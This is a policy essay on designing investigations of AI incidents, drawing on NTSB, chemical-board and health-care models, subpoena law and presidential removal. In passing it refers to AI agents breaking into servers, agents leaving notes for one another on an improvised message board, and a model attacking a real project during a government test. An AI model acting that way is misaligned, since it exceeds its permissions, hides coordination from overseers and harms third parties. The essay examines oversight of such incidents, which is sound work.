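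A subpoena would help much less with incidents that the company hasn't found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, turned up three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If an agency had subpoenaed Anthropic on 31 July for every break-in the company knew of, an honest answer would have listed three. Anthropic found the fourth through voluntary work with an outside evaluator, which is a good reason not to let subpoenas replace that work.

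The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 draft would suit AI quite well because it called for a request before a subpoena. Most developers would probably answer most requests, as Microsoft did. The subpoena power would matter for the questions a company wants to leave out, and for the one developer in four or five that decides not to take part. To work for AI, the draft would need to cover access to models as well as documents, and to shorten the wait before a subpoena when a company's logs are about to expire.

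## Does compulsion make companies and witnesses less candid?

One objection to giving the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power was that companies would become less willing to cooperate. The objection plausibly assumes that people are less candid when they expect a lawsuit. Suppose the engineer in the retailer's case realises on the first morning that they left the connection open. If they write that in the incident ticket, everyone working on the problem will see it, but the retailer's lawyer might also read it aloud in court two years later. So the engineer calls the legal department first, and the ticket mentions only "a configuration issue".

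Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a cyberattack, the lawyers who run a company's response often tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements, and frequently tell it not to write a final report, in case a court later orders the company to hand over what the firm wrote.

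Frontier developers already face private plaintiffs and existing regulators, so denying a new investigator subpoena power wouldn't make them candid. Subpoena power would reduce candor mainly if it gave plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence they couldn't otherwise get. Whether it does depends on what the investigator is allowed to do with the evidence, a problem people in aviation have been working on for decades.

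### An NTSB investigation, step by step

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has roughly 400 employees and handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It can do this only by borrowing experts from the companies it is investigating.

An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident and file a written report within 10 days. Crew members who are well enough attach their own statements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the airline must also preserve the wreckage, flight recordings, maintenance records and its internal memos about the accident until the board releases them. It may move wreckage to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage, but should first sketch or photograph where everything lay. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of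 the aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to 10 years.

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team to the scene. At the first meeting, the investigator in charge names the "parties", the organisations that will help establish the facts, which typically include the airline, the aircraft and engine makers and the unions. The FAA takes part by law, but nobody else has a right to. Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold anything relevant. Representatives can't be company lawyers or represent insurers or people claiming damages. The board's guidance, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (NTSB, 2024), also bars lawyers from the evening meetings where the teams compare findings.

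The representatives work in small groups under NTSB investigators and need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give its findings to the NTSB. A similar rule for AI would have given an investigator the results of OpenAI's internal review as well as the raw logs.

Anyone the board interviews can bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but can't testify for the witness or argue for the witness's employer. This matters to an engineer whose employer wants to blame the incident on one person's mistake.

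If cooperation fails, section 1113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the National Transportation Safety Board subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If a company refuses, the board can go directly to a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. A 2024 amendment also lets the board demand the design data it needs to simulate an accident independently. The closest equivalent for AI would be a right to run the model involved.

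Investigators then write factual reports, which the parties check for accuracy and the board publishes. The parties can submit their own theories of the cause, but only the board's staff analyse the evidence. The five board members vote on the "probable cause" in a public meeting.

The board can recommend changes at any stage, including fixes for dangers that didn't cause the accident. *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006) reports that the board had made more than 12,000 recommendations since 1967 and that about 83% had led to acceptable improvements, though some took years.

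### The report and the facts behind it

Section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code bars anyone from using a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explains that the bar doesn't cover investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit.

| Evidence | Can someone suing for damages use it? |
|---|---|
| The board's final report, including its probable cause | No |
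| Investigators' factual reports | Yes |
| The company's own records | Yes, under the ordinary rules of evidence |
| Cockpit recordings that the board hasn't published | Only if a court decides that a fair trial requires them, and with limits on who may hear them |

The ban on using the board's opinion as evidence stops a jury from treating it as a verdict. A plaintiffs' lawyer told Salon for *Crash course in ethics* (1999) that without the ban, "If you get the cop you get the verdict." But lawyers can still use the report as a guide and prove the same facts from the original records. Daily Journal notes that private lawyers can also argue for a cause other than the one the board found.

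Section 1154 is a narrow use restriction that covers only damages suits. The FAA, which watches the whole investigation as a party, can still penalise an airline. Aviation companies therefore still have plenty to fear, so fear of lawsuits can't be the only thing that determines whether they cooperate. They also have hundreds of similar aircraft in the air and need to know why one crashed.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for air accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate. Countries should keep witness statements, cockpit recordings and investigators' opinions out of other proceedings, unless a designated authority decides that the value of disclosing them outweighs the harm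 to this and future investigations. The United States has formally notified ICAO that its own law differs, because it requires the government to publish the facts of accidents. The public files of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) routinely include interviews with witnesses.

### Reports that nobody has to make

American aviation gives its strongest protection to people who volunteer information about mistakes and near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain because of a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

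The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA can't use the report for enforcement, and it waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

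The system received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic. According to AviationPros' *NTSB Wants Workers to Feel Safe Reporting Aviation Safety Concerns* (2024), Homendy, the NTSB's chair, also credited anonymous reporting with helping the industry. The NTSB itself offers less protection. In comments on the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2014), an airline trade group asked the board to protect voluntary safety information more strongly. The 2022 rules let the board keep such information private if disclosure might discourage people from volunteering it, but only if the information is unrelated to the board's investigations.

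In aviation, investigators can compel evidence after a crash, and people can use a separate, confidential system to report mistakes that nobody would otherwise know about. A country could likewise give its AI investigator the power to subpoena evidence and still let employees report near misses confidentially to a different body.

### Does the party system let companies shape the findings?

The party system relies on experts whose employers may have caused the accident. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on whether heat from air conditioning units could create flammable vapour in a nearby fuel tank. Salon reported that Boeing did have such a study, and that getting it released took three years and pressure from a senator. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

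The NTSB commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to study its methods. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation or appear to. RAND recommended bringing in more experts from universities and government laboratories. Six years later, Elias found that the board consulted such experts but still gave them a smaller role than the parties.

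Companies can also lobby the board members, who vote on the cause. An American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York in November 2001 after its tail fin broke off, and the investigators' draft put more weight on the airline's pilot training than the final report did. The members reordered the causes to emphasise the design of the rudder controls, and two of them dissented. A former chair said that both the airline and Airbus had pressed the members hard, and that this delayed the investigation but didn't change any outcome. The new order also matched the recommendations the board was about to make, which was a respectable reason to adopt it. An outsider can't easily tell whether the members changed the order for that reason or because of the lobbying, which is a drawback of the system.

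Defenders reply that the parties check one another's claims. An airline would like to blame the aircraft, the manufacturer would like to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will defend the pilots. Jim Hall, the board's chair in 1999, pointed out that Boeing had found a flaw in the 737's rudder system in its own tests and told investigators, although the redesign cost well over $100 million. But Boeing and United had earlier discovered a problem with another 737's rudder and run their own tests before telling the board.

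The opposing interests proved useful after a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The railroad's contractors feared that tank cars of vinyl chloride would explode, and officials agreed to release and burn the chemical. Its manufacturer disputed that the dangerous reaction was under way, and the NTSB concluded that the burn had been unnecessary. Fortune (2024) reported that Homendy accused the railroad of an "unprecedented and reprehensible" abuse of the party process. According to Insurance Journal (2024), she also said it had tried to manufacture evidence and had delayed or withheld information. She had twice warned the company that the board would issue subpoenas. By then the party system was working badly, and the board had to rely on the threat of compulsion.

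Companies value being a party to an investigation, which gives the board some leverage. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished information about the door plug blowout and described the investigation as a search for the person responsible. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would lose access to the evidence the board was gathering and couldn't question other participants at a hearing. But the board let Boeing remain a party. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggested that the board may have needed the expertise of Boeing's employees, and noted that the board couldn't fine the company.

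The same sanction would be weaker against a frontier developer. Most of the evidence from an AI incident is on the developer's own computers, so the developer would lose little by being shut out of the investigation. The parties would also have less reason to check one another's claims. After the Hugging Face break-in, the victim's server logs were a good check on OpenAI's account, but Hugging Face knew nothing about the alert of 27 June. An AI investigator that borrowed the party system would need more technical staff, as RAND recommended for the NTSB, and would need to use its subpoenas sooner.

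### England's protected disclosures

In health care, England has tried to combine compulsion with much stronger confidentiality. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. Since October 2023 it has had powers to enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. In return, the Health and Care Act 2022 generally forbids it to disclose "protected material", including what staff tell its investigators. It may disclose this material to address a serious and continuing safety risk. Otherwise, someone who wants the material usually has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations.

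Action against Medical Accidents, a charity that supports injured patients, objected that an official body might know what had happened to a patient and be unable to tell the family. The health service ombudsman, who investigates patients' complaints, also objected to needing a High Court order to obtain such information.

HSSIB publishes its findings, the hospital has a separate duty to tell patients about serious incidents, and the family can still get the patient's medical records. But those records may not show why a nurse ignored an alarm. If the nurse gave the reason only to HSSIB, the family may never hear it.

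England treats investigations of individual births differently. HSSIB's predecessor wrote reports for the families in those cases without the same protection, and in 2023 the programme moved to the health-care regulator. The distinction seems sensible, because a family whose baby has died needs an account of that particular birth, while an investigation into a general danger can leave out who said what. The furniture retailer also needs an account of one particular incident. An AI investigator could give it a full timeline and a list of what the agent copied without handing over the engineer's interview.

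It's hard to tell whether the English protection has made staff more candid. HSSIB's predecessor worked without it from 2017, but comparing the two is difficult because HSSIB gained the power to compel answers at the same time as the protection. In 2025 the government accepted a proposal to move HSSIB into the regulator too. The move would provide another test, though several things would again change at once.

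### Does protection increase reporting?

Air traffic controllers in Denmark used to risk punishment when they reported that two aircraft had come too close. In 2001 the country made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential and protected the people who made them from penalties. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before.

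That is 65 times as many, but most of the new reports concerned less serious events. Reports of aircraft coming too close roughly tripled, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, which is still a big improvement. The new duty to report, which carried a fine for staying silent, or the publicity around the change may explain some of the increase. The figures show that reporting can increase under compulsion when the people reporting have protection.

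Companies have responded less to legal protection in cybersecurity. A 2015 US law shielded them from liability for sharing technical signs of cyberattacks with the government. Five years later, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that few participants in the department's automated sharing programme were contributing any. Legal protection doesn't help if a company has no spare staff to prepare the information or sees no benefit in helping its competitors.

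There is fairly good evidence that protecting individuals makes them report more of their own mistakes, at least where they trust whoever receives the reports, although a count of reports can't show what the reporters left out. The evidence is weak on whether protection makes companies more open, and weaker still on whether people give fuller answers in compulsory interviews.

### How AI differs from aviation

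Anonymity would be much harder to offer in AI than in aviation. NASA can usually hide a reporter's identity by removing a few details because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report of agents leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board would immediately identify OpenAI, and perhaps a dozen people there would have known about it in May. A confidential reporting system for AI staff would need a ban on retaliation as well as a promise to remove names, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

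Competition also gives AI companies a reason to withhold information about failures. Aircraft makers compete too, but one manufacturer's crash makes passengers nervous about flying with any of them, and the industry has learned to share safety lessons. An explanation of why an AI agent escaped might reveal how its developer trains models to persist with difficult tasks, which would be useful to rivals. Keeping evidence out of court wouldn't prevent that, so the investigator would have to publish the danger and the fix without revealing the training methods.

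*Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives the FBI priority over the NTSB if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident. The board can still continue its own investigation. Separating criminal cases from accidents works reasonably well for aircraft, because bombs and hijackings are rare and usually easy to tell apart from mechanical failures.

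Almost every serious incident involving an AI agent could look like a crime at first. An agent might break into a server because a criminal told it to, or without anybody intending it, as at the Medicare site. Investigators might need the transcripts to find out which happened. If Congress copied the aviation rule unchanged, prosecutors could take priority in most of the cases the board was meant to study. It would be better for the board to give up priority only when there is evidence that a person intended the break-in.

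### Would the FTC and state investigations silence witnesses?

The door plug investigation shows how a parallel criminal inquiry can complicate a safety investigation. In March 2024, AVweb's *NTSB Chair Not Pleased With Boeing’s Cooperation On Door Plug Probe* reported that a Justice Department criminal investigation might discourage workers at Boeing or its supplier from speaking openly to the NTSB. The board found the cause but never identified who had opened the plug. Fear of prosecution may have kept someone quiet, though the missing paperwork would have made the question hard to answer anyway.

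The workers also worried about retaliation from Boeing. Rosenblatt's *NTSB chair* reports that at a hearing that August, Homendy accused the company of retaliating against two employees who had probably been involved in removing the panel. Boeing had moved them to another site. A use restriction doesn't reassure a witness who fears retaliation from their own manager.

A no-blame board investigating the Hugging Face incident would have worked alongside more investigations and lawsuits than the NTSB did. Alabama's and California's attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI, the FTC wants documents and executives' testimony, and a class action is under way. Markey's bill wouldn't stop any of them from assigning liability. If the board published its interviews, as the NTSB does, the on-call engineer who advised letting the 27 June test continue would effectively be giving evidence in all of them.

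The NTSB's right to see evidence and interview witnesses first helps a bit. An AI board with the same priority over federal agencies could question staff before their memories fade or their lawyers agree on a story. But priority doesn't protect a witness if another agency can read the transcript a month later. An engineer needs a rule that bars the use of their statement against them in any federal or state proceeding, with exceptions for lying to investigators and for deliberate wrongdoing.

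That protection should cover people, not companies' records. Logs don't become less accurate because a plaintiff may read them, and a developer that must keep complete logs can't respond to legal risk by writing less down. By contrast, the AI Incident Reporting Act restricts use of the developer's report against the developer but doesn't clearly protect the engineer.

Protecting interviews would also harm victims less in AI than in health care, because an agent's logs can show each command it ran and when, while a nurse's memory may be the only record of a decision on a hospital ward. The retailer could still prove from the logs that the agent took 4,000 records and question the engineer under oath in its own lawsuit, but it could not use the candid interview against the engineer. California's attorney general might resent a federal law that put the same interview off limits, but the office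 could still subpoena everything else.

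## Should the investigator be separate from the regulator and the government?

Protecting the engineer's interview removes one obstacle to a candid account, but another arises when the investigators have something to lose from the findings. If a regulator had approved the developer's test plan in the retailer's case, the regulator's staff would have to ask whether their colleagues should have spotted the open connection. If a government agency had run the test, the investigators might have to criticise the minister they work for.

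### Why aviation separated the two jobs

The United States took about 40 years to separate its air crash investigator from its aviation regulator. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting, a case Wheeler recalled in testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The Commerce Department regulated the airline, ran the radio beacons that pilots relied on, and investigated the crash. The department put much of the blame on the airline, but a Senate inquiry put much of it on the department. Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but two years later President Franklin Roosevelt merged its work into the body that wrote the safety rules.

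The NTSB started in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA let the manufacturer run a voluntary repair programme instead of requiring the changes. In March 1974 the same kind of door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Congress then passed a law, in force from 1975, that took the board out of the department. Congress explained that the board might have to criticise other agencies, and could do that properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them.

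The DC-10 is weaker evidence for separation than it looks, because the board made a sound recommendation while it was still inside the department, and separation couldn't have made the FAA act on it. But separation does make it easier for the board to blame the FAA afterwards, as it did over the January 2025 collision near Washington. The FAA had drawn a helicopter route very close to the approach to one of the airport's runways. Over just more than three years, the available data showed more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there. It's hard to imagine the FAA's own investigators beginning their statement of probable cause, as the board did, with the placing of that route and the FAA's failure to review it or act on warnings.

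The Army came fairly close to doing so about itself, though. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), the Army's investigation of the same collision found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". The lead investigator, a lieutenant general, recommended that Army crews in busy urban airspace carry receivers for ADS-B In, the technology the NTSB wanted. So an organisation can investigate itself honestly. But the Army finished its investigation in May 2026, and the public saw the findings only in October, after the victims' families obtained a copy and shared it. The NTSB had published its own findings months earlier.

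### When the government ran the test

The UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, raises the same problem even though no regulator was involved. The institute, which is part of the government department responsible for AI policy, had a reason to blame mainly the model's conduct, while Anthropic had a reason to blame mainly the institute's set-up. Their published assessments are some check on each other, but nobody without a stake in the outcome had a right to see both parties' evidence.

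A parliamentary committee could question ministers, but it has few people who can interpret an agent's transcripts. METR has people who can, but it would need permission from both organisations, and it depends on Anthropic for access to other work. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a better example to follow. It is part of the UK's transport department, but its chief inspector runs the investigations, and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the airlines. A small AI branch with a similar structure, outside the science department, could examine the institute's settings and Anthropic's model with equal freedom.

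The same conflict could easily arise in the United States. If a model escaped during a test by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Moran's bill would have the Secretary of Commerce investigate their own department, much as in 1935.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Separation also has drawbacks, and the US Chemical Safety Board has faced most of them. Congress created the board in 1990, modeled on the NTSB, and it started work in 1998. AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)* notes that no other agency or executive official may direct its investigations. The board can enter a plant, take testimony and subpoena records, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. TribLive reported that it has just over 40 employees and that companies tend to adopt its guidance anyway.

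After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, Transocean, the rig's owner, refused to comply with the board's subpoenas. It argued that a floating rig wasn't the kind of fixed site the board could investigate, and that the law left oil spills at sea to the NTSB. The government took Transocean to court and won in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the order in September 2014 by two votes to one. The board published the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the explosion.

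Transocean lost, but the statute's unclear wording gave it grounds for a dispute that delayed the investigation. The supply-chain clause in Markey's bill would give a developer similar grounds, and the developer's logs might expire during the dispute.

A small agency is also easy to disable. From May 2020 until early 2022, the Chemical Safety Board had only one of its five members. By 2022 it had a backlog of 17 investigations, which it cleared by the end of 2023. For the government shutdown that began in October 2025, its *CSB Lapse Plan Summary* (2025) called for sending home 40 of its 44 staff. A board this size falls behind when a few people leave because, unlike a regulator with thousands of employees, it has few others to move to an urgent case.

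The board also can't make regulators act on its recommendations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulate chemical plants, have 180 days to respond, but they can refuse, or agree and then do nothing. In 2006 the board recommended a federal standard on combustible dust. OSHA started writing one in 2009, after a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people, and dropped it in 2017. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) describes a current example. The board wants plants to have valves that workers can close from a safe distance, the lack of which has been linked to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to both regulators had been open for more than two years.

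The White House has tried repeatedly to close the board. Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025) reports its argument that the board duplicates what the EPA and OSHA can do. There is some duplication, since all three agencies may inspect the same accident site, but neither regulator has much reason to investigate whether its own rules were too weak, and the board's finding about the missing dust standard concerned OSHA. The American Chemistry Council, which represents the companies the board investigates, called the board's reports "a valuable resource" in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The industry may like the board partly because it can't issue fines, but few industries lobby to keep an agency that wastes their time.

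Congress has so far refused to close the Chemical Safety Board. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported that Congress voted in January 2026 to fund the board with $14 million until 30 September. The president has proposed $0 for the following year, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. In August, the Senate took up a stopgap to fund the government until December. The board was still issuing warnings in late November, but it can't be confident of finishing an investigation that it starts this winter.

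### One crash, two investigators

NHTSA, the road safety regulator, both writes the safety standards for cars and investigates possible defects, and it can order a recall. The NTSB, which investigates but does not regulate, also looks into some road crashes, so the two agencies have sometimes investigated the same one.

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a safety defect. That September the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash, because it let the driver ignore the road for long periods. It recommended better monitoring of drivers and limits on where such systems would work. More than two years later Tesla still hadn't formally replied. In 2020 the NTSB also criticised NHTSA for overseeing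 these systems too loosely.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021, after a series of other crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings and checks on drivers. The separate board had identified the problem six years earlier but couldn't get anyone to act on it. NHTSA could get a recall but had cleared the system in 2017, partly because it was asking the narrower question of whether there was a defect in the legal sense. An AI regulator that investigated only breaches of its rules would likewise be prone to miss problems that broke no rule.

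A country that can afford both should have a separate board to look for causes and a regulator with its own staff to check compliance and order repairs. If Congress will pay for only one, the choice depends on which failure seems worse. A regulator is better when an agent is still running and someone has to stop it, while a board is more useful when several companies share a fault that nobody yet understands.

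### Can a president dismiss the investigators?

A board outside the regulator can still be under the president's control. On 5 May 2025 the White House emailed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of the NTSB, to end his appointment immediately. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. In March 2026 President Trump removed a Republican member, Todd Inman, and this time the White House alleged misconduct and missed meetings as its reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB board member fired over reports of misconduct and misuse of resources*.

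The NTSB's vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced in August that he would retire on 2 October. Ryan (2026) noted in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that this would leave three members unless someone joined first. The board needs at least three members to use its powers, so one more departure could leave it unable to act.

Brown sued. His lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) argued that Congress may protect members of an expert board from dismissal if the board doesn't wield substantial executive power. While his case was pending, the Supreme Court decided a similar one, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), about Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the FTC. The Court held by six to three on 29 June that the Constitution puts all executive power in the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the people who exercise it. It overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the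 FTC's commissioners. The Court relied on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies, and sue them.

Those three powers belong to a regulator, and an investigation board needn't have any of them. The majority left some room for bodies without them, citing an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. A board that only finds facts and publishes them might fit that description.

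On 31 October Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's case, holding that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress can't shield them from removal. A higher court could disagree, and the NTSB hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, which an AI board wouldn't need to do. But the decision makes it unlikely that Markey's five-year terms would protect its members. In October the Supreme Court also let the dismissal of a labour board member stand without comment (Naham, 2026, *SCOTUS rejects Trump-fired board member claiming judge-like 'protections' for 'unpopular' moves*).

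The more power a board has over companies, the more executive that power looks. A judge is therefore more likely to let the president dismiss its members if the board can go to court itself to enforce a subpoena, as the NTSB can. Its members would have a somewhat better claim to protection if the board had to ask the Attorney General to enforce its subpoenas, but the administration could then end an inquiry by refusing. Congress should probably let the board go to court itself, because protection from removal looks doubtful either way.

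*Slaughter* also affects inquiries already under way. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the president can now fire the agency's leaders at will. A future president could tell the agency to drop the case or press harder for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### The June order against Anthropic

The fear of political misuse became more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treated the episode as part of a licensing system that exists in practice, though the president's executive order on AI that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the debate over the order, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called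 for an independent agency.

The department didn't need the power to investigate incidents to do this. But under Moran's bill, the same Secretary could also subpoena a developer's records and question its staff under oath. A company that had just lost its best products for almost three weeks might hand over far more than the law required, and one on good terms with the administration might get easier questions. Either could happen without anyone planning it, as long as the company's lawyers knew what powers the Secretary had.

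There is a serious case for presidential control. If a model is dangerous, someone has to be able to act within days, and voters can punish a president who gets it wrong. The majority in *Slaughter* made a general version of this argument, that people should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. The argument is persuasive for orders to withdraw a product but less so for investigations, because the findings may embarrass the president, and voters can't punish a failure that investigators never disclose.

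*Slaughter* came 17 days after the order and made Khanna's idea much harder to carry out. An agency that set and enforced rules for frontier developers would have the same powers the Court listed, so its heads would answer to the president whatever the statute called them.

### Investigators from the industry

A board that is independent of politicians can still be influenced by the companies it investigates. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for a frontier developer or used to, and many own shares in it. Even a scrupulous investigator who left OpenAI a year ago with $4 million of its stock might prefer to conclude that an incident was caused by an unlucky network setting rather than by the way OpenAI trains its agents.

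The NTSB has long had a milder form of this problem. Graham came from Textron Aviation, an aircraft maker. Brown's seat went to John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive and pilot, whom the Senate confirmed by 50 votes to 45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). The airliner in the Washington collision was flying for American Airlines. The board voted on the cause before DeLeeuw arrived, and there's no sign that either man has favoured a former employer. But his appointment shows that political control can bring industry influence with it, since a president can fill an empty seat with an industry executive.

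The Cyber Safety Review Board had a more direct conflict, because some of its members still worked for technology companies. Wheeler told the senators that if the NTSB worked that way, Boeing's chief pilot would be helping to run its investigations. Trey Herr argued that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would be so cut off from the systems it studied that its work would be "nearly meaningless". He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise who step in when someone has to stand aside. John Miller said that some members of the Information Technology Industry Council valued having security firms on the board for their view of the wider threat, while others feared that competitors would bias its work.

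Herr's scheme suits AI, but recusals could leave the board with barely enough members to hear a case. If two of five members had once worked for OpenAI, they would have to stand aside in an OpenAI case, and with a quorum of three, one illness would then halt it. The rules should at least require members and senior investigators to sell their shares in any developer, stay out of cases about a recent employer, and wait a year or two before joining a company they have investigated. Long waits would put off good candidates, since developers pay far more than the government. Full-time technical staff with no plans to return to industry would reduce these conflicts of interest, but a new board would take years to train them.

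### Which safeguards survive?

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) set out several tools that Congress can apparently still use, including Senate confirmation, quorums, supermajority votes and general procedural rules. Combined with some that a safety investigator would need anyway, they compare roughly like this:

| Safeguard | After *Slaughter* | How an administration could still get round it |
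|---|---|---|
| Removal only for good cause | Probably invalid for a board with strong powers | By dismissing the member |
| Senate confirmation | Valid | By leaving seats empty, or relying on a friendly majority |
| A quorum | Valid | By dismissing members until the board can't act |
| A two-thirds vote to close a case or withhold a report | Probably valid | By replacing enough members |
| A duty to investigate certain incidents and publish the facts by a deadline | Probably valid | By cutting staff and money |
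| A duty to send Congress the evidence as the case proceeds | Probably valid | By delaying, or disputing the duty in court |

Some of these safeguards can backfire. A quorum stops one loyal member from running the board alone, but it also lets a president disable the board by keeping seats empty. The law could therefore let career investigators preserve evidence and continue interviews during vacancies. A supermajority should be required to close a case but not to open one, because otherwise either party could block an investigation of a company it liked.

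Career staff may need protection as well. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still cover federal workers. If a president could replace the investigators too, the duties to publish and to inform Congress would matter even more.

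Requiring a president to explain a dismissal gives an investigator less protection than it seems to. The law already requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A judge later ruled that this was illegal but didn't give them their jobs back.

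Duties that apply before anyone is dismissed are stronger. If the law had required the Cyber Safety Review Board to publish a factual update every 30 days, the public might at least have received one from its Salt Typhoon inquiry before the inquiry was abandoned. An AI board could publish its timeline, list of affected systems and open questions on a similar schedule, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

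Congress could also put the investigator in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. An investigator in that branch would fit the Court's remark about investigations that help Congress to legislate. But the Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The investigator might therefore need a congressional committee to issue each subpoena against a company, and the committee's majority might refuse. The states have more freedom, because *Slaughter* interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution. California could set up an investigation board whose members serve fixed terms, and the president couldn't remove them.

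## What limits do rights, privilege, secrecy and borders put on compelled evidence?

Even a board that no president can dismiss would face legal objections when it sought evidence from a developer. Asked for the records of the break-in at the furniture retailer, the developer could object that officials needed a warrant, that the engineer might incriminate themselves, that the forensic report was privileged, that the training methods were trade secrets, or that the transcripts contained customers' private conversations. If the investigator were foreign, the developer could also object that the servers were in another country. Most of these objections only affect how an investigator has to work, but a few can block access to evidence.

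### Subpoenas and searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant to search. Companies have long argued that an order to produce documents is a search. The Supreme Court largely rejected this argument in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), after two newspaper publishers refused to show their records to the official who enforced the minimum wage law. The Court found no actual search because nobody had entered the publishers' offices or seized anything. The official therefore did not need probable cause, but the demand had to be authorised, relevant and reasonably limited.

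The publishers also wanted the official to prove that the wage law covered them before seeing any records. The Court disagreed, because the official needed the records to find out. A frontier developer might say that an AI law doesn't cover its research prototype. That argument shouldn't defeat a subpoena if the statute lets the investigator examine whether the law applies, but Transocean's dispute with the Chemical Safety Board shows how much time a company can gain by raising it. Congress could reduce the delay by stating that the investigator may demand evidence to establish whether an incident falls within its remit.

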